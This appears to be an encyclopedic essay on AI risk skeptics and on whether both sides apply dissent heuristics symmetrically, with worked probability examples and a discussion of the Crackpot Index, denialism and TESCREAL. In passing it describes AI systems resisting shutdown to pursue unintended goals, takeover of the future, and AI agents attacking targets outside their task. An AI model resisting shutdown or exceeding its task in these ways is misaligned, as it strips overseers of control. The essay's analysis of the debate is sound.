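# AI risk skeptics as self-described dissenters, and whether both sides judge dissent by the same standard

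## Who the AI risk skeptics are and how people judge dissenters

AI risk skeptics are people who doubt that advanced artificial intelligence threatens humanity. Some think the danger is unlikely or overstated, while others think that talking about it distracts from harms AI already causes. Skeptics may be enthusiastic about the technology or strongly dislike it. Their opponents, AI risk advocates, argue that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people, and that preventing this should be a priority.

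Many skeptics describe themselves as dissenters from a rich and well-connected AI safety establishment. Safety advocates tell an outsider story too, about the years when hardly any AI researcher took them seriously. Some advocates have called their critics deniers and cranks. Which side is the establishment depends on whether one counts supporters, money, public office or press attention, all of which have shifted over the past twenty years.

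### The claim and its changing reputation

The advocates' argument, in its simplest form, is that companies are building more capable AI systems each year, and sooner or later one will outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, including AI design. Engineers do not write a modern system's goals line by line. They train the system, and training may leave it with goals that nobody intended. Such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach its goals while off, and people might then be unable to overrule it. The system would not have to be malicious. Skeptics dispute different steps of this argument. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, denies that a superintelligent machine would have any built-in desire to preserve itself.

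In the 2000s, few people made this case, and most of them worked outside mainstream AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", and the institute aimed to reduce the risk that it would end in catastrophe.

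The AI profession mostly dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel of prominent researchers on AI's long-term future. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They associated such fears with the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists. One subgroup suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The chairs added that AI scientists at the time openly called their field's progress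 somewhat disappointing.

The panel's members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. By Selman's account, a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds within five years, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. There was still no agreement on what to do.

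Money arrived during the same period, much of it through effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with evidence and reason. Philosophers at Oxford were among those who founded the movement around 2010, and its early recommendations favored cheap, well-tested help for the poor, such as mosquito nets against malaria. Many members came to believe that preventing human extinction would do even more good, because so many future lives depend on it, and they ranked AI high among the possible causes. Donors in the movement, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have since funded much AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and later invested early in the AI company Anthropic. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist and AI risk advocate Roman Yampolskiy,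 described research centers "springing up at many top universities" and named Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and MIT.

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the skeptical panel of 2009, also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders did not. Despite these signatories, the center introduced the statement with an outsider's complaint that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

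By autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for slower development. As recently as January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models, though not to stop. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process close to the one the 2009 panel had doubted, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. He still thought that the pause some people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

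Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules that protect them from competitors. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a commercial race was a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the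 race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Three camps of skeptics

Sacks and Karpf both distrust the executives but want nearly opposite things. Such disagreements are common throughout AI risk skepticism, and much of the public argument involves three camps.

AI ethics critics hold that present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploited labor matter more than extinction scenarios. Prominent critics include Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender. They accept that AI is dangerous but reject the idea that the main danger is a future machine escaping control, and they focus on the companies that build and sell today's systems.

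Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster and see safety regulation as the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a well-known example. Many accelerationists expect AI to become about as powerful as the advocates expect, but they deny that it will turn against people or that slowing down would make anyone safer. They often argue that a slowdown in the United States would let China catch up, an argument that Sacks and others pressed in September 2026.

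Scaling skeptics think that making current language models larger will not produce general intelligence, the ability to handle any intellectual task a person can. (A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.) The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued this for years. Scaling skeptics think accelerationists and AI risk advocates make the same mistaken forecast, though accelerationists welcome the predicted outcome and risk advocates dread it.

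An ethics critic may want strict laws for AI companies where an accelerationist wants almost none, and a scaling skeptic may think both overrate what AI can do. Their objections vary even more. Yampolskiy sorted the objections into six classes, including ones about priorities (superintelligence is too far off to worry about), technical ones (people can always turn the machine off) and ethical ones. One ethical objection is that people should let the smarter beings win, which disputes whether a takeover is worth preventing without addressing how likely it is.

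### Riley's nine groups

Three camps are still a simplification. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided the debate into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and bad. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and counts himself an AI skeptic, thought this was badly wrong. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) proposed nine groups and warned that even these were incomplete. The last column of the table below matches each group to the nearest of the three camps, where there is one.

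| Riley's group | What its members generally hold | Nearest camp |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists: cognitive science | Language models match patterns well but are weak at reasoning and abstraction | Scaling skeptics |
| Scientists: neuroscience and linguistics | Models reproduce the surface of language, which does not prove understanding | Scaling skeptics, loosely |
| Skeptics of AI art and literature | Art and writing express something essential about being human | None |
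| Skeptics of AI in education | Education technology overpromises, and AI tempts students to skip the thinking | None |
| Sociocultural scholars, "the DAIR wing" | AI continues a long history of technology as a tool of oppression | AI ethics critics |
| Sociocultural commentators, "the neo-Luddite wing" | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on workers | AI ethics critics, in part |
| Skeptics of AI doom, "the Princeton School" | AI can do harm but is not powerful enough to kill everyone | None |
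| Technical skeptics | It is worth learning how the systems work and where they fail | None |
| Gary Marcus | Scientific, economic and social criticism together | Scaling skeptics, among others |

The Princeton School is the only group on the list that gets its name and place from a view about extinction, and it fits none of the three camps. Its leading members, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, like some uses of AI and want governments to regulate it as they do other technologies. Accelerationists are not on the list because Riley was describing people who are skeptical of AI, and accelerationists are skeptical only of the danger. A person can also be an AI skeptic without stating a view on human survival. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Riley listed among the technical skeptics, accepted the label in a short post with the same title as Riley's, which did not mention extinction (Willison,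 2024). Riley placed Bengio "adjacent" to the movement for acknowledging the limits of current models, although Bengio had signed the extinction statement the year before.

Some skeptics belong to the same circle as the advocates. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, keeps a list of skeptical posts titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, which includes several that users rated highly. Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk had 375 points, and Quintin Pope's objections to Yudkowsky had 363.

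### Five rules of thumb for judging a dissenter

Few people can check these arguments for themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice, while remaining a novice, can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. Laypeople usually do better to judge the speakers in this way than to settle the issue themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the second option as extremely unpromising because training gives the experts such an edge.

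A dissent heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging a dissenter by signs other than the argument, such as manner, motive, number of supporters or past record. Policy makers use similar rules. In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian parliamentarians, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) suggested asking which side has more supporters, what interests or biases the experts have, and what their track records are. They cautioned that each question has weaknesses and that the questions work better in combination. Five heuristics come up often in the dispute over AI risk.

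Crank detection means dismissing a claim because its author has traits typical of people who are usually wrong. For example, if a man outside a railway station hands out photocopied pages, half of them in capitals, that claim to refute Einstein and accuse the universities of a cover-up, most commuters dismiss them without checking the equations.

In Galileo reasoning, people take rejection by an establishment as a sign that the rejected person may be right. For example, an inventor turned down by every bank tells her family that people laughed at the Wright brothers too. *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012), published by Science or Not, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's reply to this reasoning: "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Science or Not, a website on how to recognize bad science, lists a claim of persecution by the scientific establishment as a red flag. The same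 complaint can therefore count for a dissenter under Galileo reasoning and against them under crank detection.

People who use the heuristic of motive and money judge a claim by what the speaker stands to gain if others believe it. For example, a driver who hears from a garage that the car needs new brakes might get a second opinion because the garage sells brakes.

Judging by headcount means siding with the larger number of qualified people. If four plumbers say a pipe must be replaced and a fifth says it will last another decade, a householder who judges this way replaces it. The 2023 extinction statement was an open appeal to headcount, since one of its stated purposes was to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts were worried.

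Judging people by their track record means trusting them according to how their earlier claims turned out. Someone who has wrongly predicted a crash in house prices every year for ten years will not persuade many people in the eleventh.

Each of these signs is informative only to the extent that it is more common among people who are right than among people who are wrong, or the reverse. Whether people apply the rules symmetrically is a separate question. Symmetric use means applying the same test equally strictly to one's own side and the other, whatever the verdicts. A football supporter who immediately accepts a penalty for the home team but wants three replays before accepting one for the visitors is not applying the same standard to both.

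Applying the motive test symmetrically means asking what people on both sides of the AI debate stand to gain. Yampolskiy argued that researchers and executives whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. Sacks suspected executives of warning about danger because they would profit from regulation. A reader who discounts a company scientist's reassurance because of stock options has to ask, just as strictly, what a chief executive gains from a warning and what a safety researcher's next grant depends on. The same test may still give different results for the two sides.

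## What a dissenter's situation says about whether the dissenter is right

People who use Galileo reasoning treat a dissenter's complaint that experts refuse to listen as evidence that the dissenter is right, while people who use crank detection treat it as evidence that the dissenter is wrong. Simple arithmetic suggests that both groups give the complaint too much weight.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 outsiders each claim to have overturned an expert view, and that 10 of them are right. Suppose also that 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones say that experts are silencing them. Then 602 people make this complaint, and 8 of them are right. For a listener who knows nothing else about a claimant, the complaint raises the chance that the claimant is right from 1% to about 1.3%.

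A confirmed prediction is much stronger evidence that a claimant is right. If half of the right claimants but only 5% of the wrong ones have made a specific prediction that came true, that group contains 5 right claimants and about 50 wrong ones, so the chance that a claimant in it is right rises to about 9%.

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears among people who are right than among people who are wrong. It is 80/60, or about 1.3, for the complaint and 50/5, or 10, for the prediction. Multiplying the odds before hearing of the sign by this ratio gives the odds afterward. The claimants' odds of being right start at 1 to 99, and one confirmed prediction raises them to 10 to 99. A second confirmed prediction, if independent of the first, would raise them to 100 to 99, slightly better than even.

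| What the listener knows | Right claimants (of 10) | Wrong claimants (of 990) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 990 | – | 1% |
| Says experts are silencing them | 8 | 594 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Made a specific prediction that came true | 5 | 49.5 | 10 | 9.2% |
| Both, if the two signs are independent | 4 | 29.7 | 13.3 | 11.9% |

People who argue from Galileo consider only the dissenters who turned out to be right. Most people who overturned an orthodoxy may well have been ridiculed first, but that is uninformative without knowing how many people were ridiculed and simply wrong, and hardly anyone writes their biographies. People trying to spot cranks can make the opposite mistake and treat a complaint of ridicule as strong evidence that the claimant is wrong. If 60% of the right claimants and 80% of the wrong ones complained, hearing the complaint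 would lower the chance that a claimant is right only from 1% to 0.75%.

A dissenter's starting chance of being right often matters more than the complaint. If 300 of the 1,000 claimants were right, as might happen among trained researchers arguing about their own field, the same complaint would raise the chance from 30% to 36%. LeCun and Hinton disagree about AI risk, so at least one of them is badly wrong, but both are trained researchers and start with a better chance of being right than an unknown amateur.

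A dissenter's complaint of bad treatment can also be accurate and still reveal little about whether the dissenter's claim is true. *Breaking the siege*, a guide for scientists under outside pressure, cites a 1990s survey in which more than half of Australian scientists believed that speaking out on environmental issues might harm their careers or funding. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend sent *Nature* a paper that challenged a core belief of conservation biology. One reviewer argued that the paper had to meet a higher standard for acceptance because its policy implications were large, according to *The Science Police* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Vellend could fairly complain about that, but whether the paper was right still depended on its data.

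### The crackpot index

*The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, scores revolutionary theories of physics for signs that their author is a crank. Everyone starts with −5 points. A statement that nearly everybody agrees is false adds 1 point, a word in capitals adds 5, and comparing oneself favorably to Einstein adds 10. Comparing oneself to Galileo, or suggesting that a modern Inquisition is at work, adds 40, as does alleging a conspiracy by the "scientific establishment". The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without making any concrete, testable predictions.

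Baez had spent a lot of time moderating a physics newsgroup and presumably knew cranks well. The index is partly a joke, and it adds 20 points for emailing Baez to complain about it. Adding up points would be a sound way to combine evidence if each value reflected how much more common a sign is among cranks, and if the signs were independent. Nobody seems to have measured how much more common each sign is, and another version of *The CRACKPOT Index* gives 30 points for Galileo and 40 for the missing predictions. The signs aren't independent either, because a resentful person is likely to mention the ridicule, the conspiracy and the Inquisition, and so gets three penalties for one trait.

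Both sides of the AI dispute would score points on the Crackpot Index. An advocate who brings up the years of mockery gets 20, and a skeptic who alleges that a rich safety establishment is conspiring to bury criticism gets 40. People rarely score themselves, but *Crackpot Index* (1998), a post to a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to transform humanity through technology, suggested that several of the index's provisions "could be taken to heart on this list."

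### Choosing between two experts

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices usually cannot check an expert's premises, but they can notice whether the expert answers objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably suspect that the first has more expertise. He puts much less trust in quick, polished answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject.

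On headcount, Goldman used likelihood ratios too. Call the disputed claim H and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is the product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The second fraction is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, both of its probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. A thousand disciples who follow a guru in either of these ways add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Y adds something only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, for instance because Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for holes in X's reasoning.

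The value of the 2023 extinction statement as evidence depends on why each person signed it, which the list of names does not show. Someone who signed only because Hinton had signed adds nothing to the evidence of Hinton's own signature, but someone who signed after trying and failing to refute his argument adds a good deal. Similarly, a skeptic who merely repeats LeCun's view adds no further evidence for it.

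Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, ordinary people could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Track records work less well for AI risk, because if advanced AI does take control, nobody will benefit from learning who predicted it. Observers have to rely on smaller, earlier forecasts, and the two sides may disagree about which of those are relevant to the large one.

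### When motive is evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. If a tobacco company's statistician publishes a calculation with all the data, any competent person can check it, and who pays the statistician has no bearing on whether it is correct. But if the statistician reports finding nothing worrying in the company's private files, outsiders have only the statistician's word, and they have good reason to ask who pays for it. So motive matters to the extent that listeners rely on trust, and laypeople in a technical dispute rely on it a great deal.

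Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that anyone distorted results. Even so, a reader learns little from a favorable company-funded report when so few company-funded reports are unfavorable.

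Guesses about motive can also be badly wrong. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. After he publicly criticized anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate scientific claims, he was accused of taking tobacco money and expelled from a discussion list, as he recounted in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects?* His accusers inferred that he was taking the money from the opinion he expressed. But a campaigner for smoking bans has little to gain from playing down the effects of smoke, which if anything makes such criticism more credible.

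### The marks of denialism

The accusation against Siegel fitted a familiar pattern, since tobacco companies really had recruited scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, drew on that history to describe five marks by which public health scientists could recognize denialists:

- They explain scientific agreement as a conspiracy.
- They put forward fake experts and often smear the real ones.
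- They pick out isolated papers that suit them, or attack the weakest papers on the other side.
- They demand more certainty than research can provide.
- They misrepresent opponents and use faulty logic.

Diethelm and McKee observed that denialists tend to see their isolation as a sign of courage and often compare themselves to Galileo. They also described "inversionism", a tactic in which people accuse others of faults they have themselves. Their example is a 1983 Philip Morris report that portrayed research on smoking and health as the product of an "anti-smoking industry".

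The marks of denialism fit the tobacco companies well, but the definition behind them limits their use elsewhere. Diethelm and McKee define denialism as using rhetoric to create the appearance of legitimate debate "where there is none", so anyone applying the label must already know that there is no legitimate debate. Likewise, a fake expert is someone whose views contradict established knowledge, so identifying one requires knowing what is established. Decades of research have settled both points for smoking and lung cancer.

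AI risk has nothing comparable. Yampolskiy has used the word "denial" for AI risk skepticism, but at the time of the skeptical 2009 panel it would have fitted the advocates better. Inversionism is even harder to diagnose, because each side says the other is the well-funded campaign, and nobody can tell whether that is true without checking the funding.

Other critics objected to the label itself. In a post on Judith Curry's climate blog, West (2016) called the framing "inadequately testable". Reason's *If You Question the Deadliness of Secondhand Smoke* complained that Diethelm and McKee had grouped people who question the hazards of secondhand smoke with Holocaust deniers. Siegel's case shows why that matters, since he accepted that secondhand smoke does serious harm and disputed only some claims about it. Diethelm and McKee count it as a fallacy to insist that passive smoking causes either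 a whole range of diseases or none, and classifying people only as denialist or not invites a similar mistake.

Diethelm and McKee advised scientists to stop debating the subject with denialists and to expose their tactics instead. So people who call someone a denialist are also deciding how to treat them. The philosopher Kappel argues that, in general, people who call a dissent unreasonable are seldom just describing it and are more often taking a position on what others should do about it.

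### Can a general rule pick out bad dissent?

Philosophers have looked for a rule that would identify harmful dissent more reliably. Two popular proposals require dissenters to respond to criticism and to share with everyone else some standards for judging theories. Intemann and de Melo-Martín argued in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014) that neither works. They concluded in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* that targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy is "both misguided and dangerous".

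Boaz Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, sets out their case and tries to answer it. If the rule is to ignore dissenters who fail to respond to criticism, somebody has to judge whether they have responded, and in a long dispute each side usually thinks the other has avoided its best point. A rule about shared standards has a similar problem, because both sides may accept a method but disagree about whether someone used it correctly. Bad faith is no easier to judge, since scientists do research for many reasons.

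The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a more elaborate test. They condemned dissent that meets three conditions: wrongly rejecting the accepted view would do severe harm, the dissenting research breaks conventional standards, and the dissent protects producers at the public's expense. The tobacco companies' dissent met all three. But people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt that childhood vaccines are safe, threaten drug companies' profits, so the test misses two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent.

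Miller himself condemns dissent that meets any one of three conditions: it came about through a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying; acting on it would put the risk of error unfairly on some people, such as the powerless; or it uses a standard of evidence outside the workable range. Scientists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Miller thinks 6% would have served equally well, but not 45%, which would let in results barely better than chance. He also objects to choosing a standard that rules out an unwelcome answer. In one experiment on genetically modified corn, almost all the ladybugs that ate it had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybugs.

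Sometimes the two sides disagree about the risks themselves. HIV deniers say that the drugs cause AIDS, so they see treatment as the unfair risk. Miller advises asking what best explains each side's belief. Knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when its members mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence, and differ in background and politics. If money or personal investment best explains the dissent, policy makers can set it aside. Miller applies this test to Copernicus, who put the sun at the center but could not explain why the earth seems to stand still. Miller concludes that Copernicus guessed correctly without knowing, and that his opponents did not know either, because the Church blocked rival views. Copernicus is therefore a poor example for the many Galileo-style arguments that cite him, even though he turned out to be right.

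Miller's account seems to work well for AIDS but only partly for AI risk. Advocates say that AI companies are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Accelerationists answer that a slowdown would give China the lead. Each side can accuse the other of imposing an unfair risk, and there is no broad consensus to settle the dispute. The rule about standards of evidence is more useful here. A skeptic breaks it by accepting only an actual catastrophe as evidence of danger. An advocate also breaks it by treating an AI's bad behavior as proof that it is dangerous and its good behavior as proof that it is deceiving us.

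### Isolated demands for rigor

People can also set a reasonable standard and apply it only to their opponents, which Scott Alexander (2014), in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, called an isolated demand for rigor. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who is worried about AI, imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus taught that nobody steps into the same river twice. Whenever a rancher catches him, he explains that identity does not exist, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought. But when he deposits his loot at a bank, he expects the banker to recognize him as the same man next week.

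In Alexander's scientific version, a "Science Czar" reviews research on the minimum wage. The czar rejects one favorable study because its statistical threshold is too lax, another because it shows only a correlation, and a huge randomized trial because other such trials might have gone unpublished. Then someone finds a statistically insignificant trend toward harm in six Ohio restaurants, and the czar declares the matter closed. Each objection is sound, so none of them alone would have revealed the czar's double standard. Alexander's test is whether people are equally willing to apply their argument to everything else.

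In the early 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris promoted guidelines under which an odds ratio of 2 or less, meaning that exposure at most doubles the odds of a disease, would not count as strong evidence of causation. The guidelines would have discounted a large body of research, including work on secondhand smoke. Yet Diethelm and McKee report that as late as 2008 Japan Tobacco International was still citing a paper with major flaws that had found no harm from secondhand smoke.

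A stricter standard is not always a sign of bias. The reviewer of Vellend's paper could argue that mistakes about conservation policy are harmful, and that conclusions that could do serious harm need better evidence. But the reviewer should then be just as strict with an alarming paper whose policy implications were equally large. In the AI debate, a skeptic might demand a controlled experiment before accepting any warning, then accept "we can always switch it off" without one. An advocate might pick apart that claim but accept a thought experiment about a runaway machine. People may not notice that they are applying different standards, a tendency psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

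In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander draws a related distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Violence, stirring speeches and well-made documentaries are all symmetric. A tobacco company, for example, can hire a film crew as easily as a health agency can. Logical argument is asymmetric because, when people do it properly, it favors whoever is right. In terms of the earlier example, winning with a symmetric weapon has a likelihood ratio of 1. Alexander also warns against treating vaccine denial as the model for all disagreement, because one side is rarely so obviously right.

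Each side of the AI risk debate can accuse the other of failing to make testable predictions, the fault that carries the heaviest penalty in Baez's index. In a LessWrong discussion between AI risk advocates and their critics, one participant called it a huge red flag that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by this person's account, thought doom more than 99% likely yet made no unusual predictions about anything that would happen before then. An advocate replied that skeptics who expected the same progress in the meantime were not making any distinctive predictions either, and called the demand for predictions a symmetric weapon when people use it to attack the other side.

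The advocate is right that events both sides expect cannot favor either side, since their likelihood ratio is 1. But the critic has a point about confidence. Being 99% sure of doom requires a detailed theory of how advanced AI will behave, and such a theory should have some consequences that people can check early. Someone who puts the danger at 10% is much less obliged to offer checkable predictions. Someone who is 99% sure that everything will be fine is about as obliged to offer them as the institute is.

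### Which side is the establishment

People have to decide who the outsider is before they can count outsider status for or against anyone. *Dissent in science* points out that the few climate scientists who question the mainstream view have the fossil fuel industry behind them. These scientists are a small minority in their field, but they are not obviously outsiders when it comes to money.

Both sides of the AI risk debate can choose which powerful opponents to point to. A skeptic can point to the company heads who signed the extinction statement and to the billionaire donors behind AI safety research. An advocate can point to the money that companies put into building AI, and to officials and investors who oppose regulation. A critic at a small ethics institute and a researcher at a small safety nonprofit can both truthfully say that their opponents include some of the richest people in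 the world. Both sides can also choose which years to discuss, and advocates tend to recall the 2000s while skeptics tend to talk about the years since 2023.

Each side can thus truthfully call itself the outsider by picking a measure on which it is weaker. A fair comparison would require choosing the measure and the date before seeing which side comes out as the outsider. Even then, the result would reveal little about who is right, because a side is about as likely to be the outsider when it is right as when it is wrong.

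### Equal tests and unequal verdicts

Judging both sides by the same standard does not require reaching the same verdict on both, so it is not false balance, the error of presenting a settled question as an even contest. Goldman discusses a case in which creationists outnumber evolutionary scientists. He considers how independent the members of each group are, and he would still not advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more heavily on the opinions of their leaders.

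Readers can treat both sides equally without hearing every case from the beginning. A patent examiner who has seen a hundred perpetual-motion machines fail can reject the next one quickly, because those failures are reason to think it very unlikely to work. Both sides of the AI dispute claim to have a similar record of failures to cite. Skeptics cite prophets who wrongly predicted the end of the world, and advocates cite experts who wrongly said machines would never do certain things. A reader can reject a new claim that quickly only after showing that it belongs with one of those groups of failures, which requires looking at the argument.

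## AI ethics critics and the charge that AI safety is a billionaires' project

AI ethics critics argue that a few very rich people fund AI safety research and so decide what it studies. Timnit Gebru made this charge in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), published weeks after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest funders.

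By Gebru's account, billionaires close to effective altruism feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would wipe out humanity, so they funded companies that promised to build a beneficial version, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then set off a race to build larger models, which spread disinformation and hateful text. "Research priorities follow the funding," Gebru wrote, and she argued that the field therefore promised a glorious future while its products harmed marginalized people in the present.

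Most of the essay describes the people on the other side. Gebru calls effective altruists "overwhelmingly white male", names seven rich donors, and notes that one AI safety workshop was offering $100,000 in prizes for papers. She presents herself as an outsider by mentioning that Google fired her after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google says she resigned, according to TIME. She says little about whether an AI could escape human control, beyond calling the apocalypse "hypothetical" and saying that "the privileged few" imagined it.

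Her claim about the race has more substance. She reports that OpenAI stopped people from sharing realistic faces made with its image generator, then dropped the rule after a new competitor mocked such measures as "paternalistic". An AI risk advocate could accept this and conclude that donors who feared AI had sped up its development by mistake. That would be a serious criticism of the donors, but it would not make their fear less reasonable.

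Money also cannot explain the belief in AI risk as a whole. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, years before effective altruism existed. Effective altruism's donors also pay for mosquito nets, and their funding is not evidence against the danger of malaria. Money better explains how quickly the field grew once the donors arrived.

### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a longer version of the case. Their acronym TESCREAL covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, used investigative reporting to trace financial ties, and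 drew on histories of eugenics. They concluded that the wish to build AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism, which eugenicists first developed. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation about the paper, Gebru said that the eugenics angle had been her main interest.

An idea's origins may be a reason to ask whether its supporters care equally about everyone, especially if, as Gebru and Torres argue, discriminatory attitudes are still common among them. But inferring from those origins that AI will stay under control would be the genetic fallacy.

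The TESCREAL label also covers people who disagree about the danger. The billionaires it covers include Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on AI risk, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks safety regulation is the greater threat. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true, but one camp expects AI to kill everyone before that future arrives and the other does not. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asked whether the label is informative. It may help explain what the two camps hope for, but it cannot help anyone choose between their forecasts.

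Gebru and Torres do make one argument about danger, in an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Engineers can test a system that has a specific job, such as car brakes, because they know which speeds, loads and road surfaces to try. A company building a machine for every possible task cannot list the conditions to test, so it cannot show that the machine is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with narrow, well-defined uses.

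Many AI risk advocates would agree with nearly all of that. They also say that nobody knows how to check whether a very general system is safe. Gebru and Torres have other harms in mind, such as pollution, discrimination and companies escaping accountability, but if their argument is right, it makes AGI more worrying.

### Feeling like an outsider

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, claims outsider status most openly. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending an AGI conference to attending a service of someone else's faith. He writes that people there apologize before voicing doubts, and that using the wrong vocabulary marks someone as an outsider. He calls a skeptic "the worst thing you can be in the AI world". Yet he describes the other side as well-meaning experts rather than cynics or frauds.

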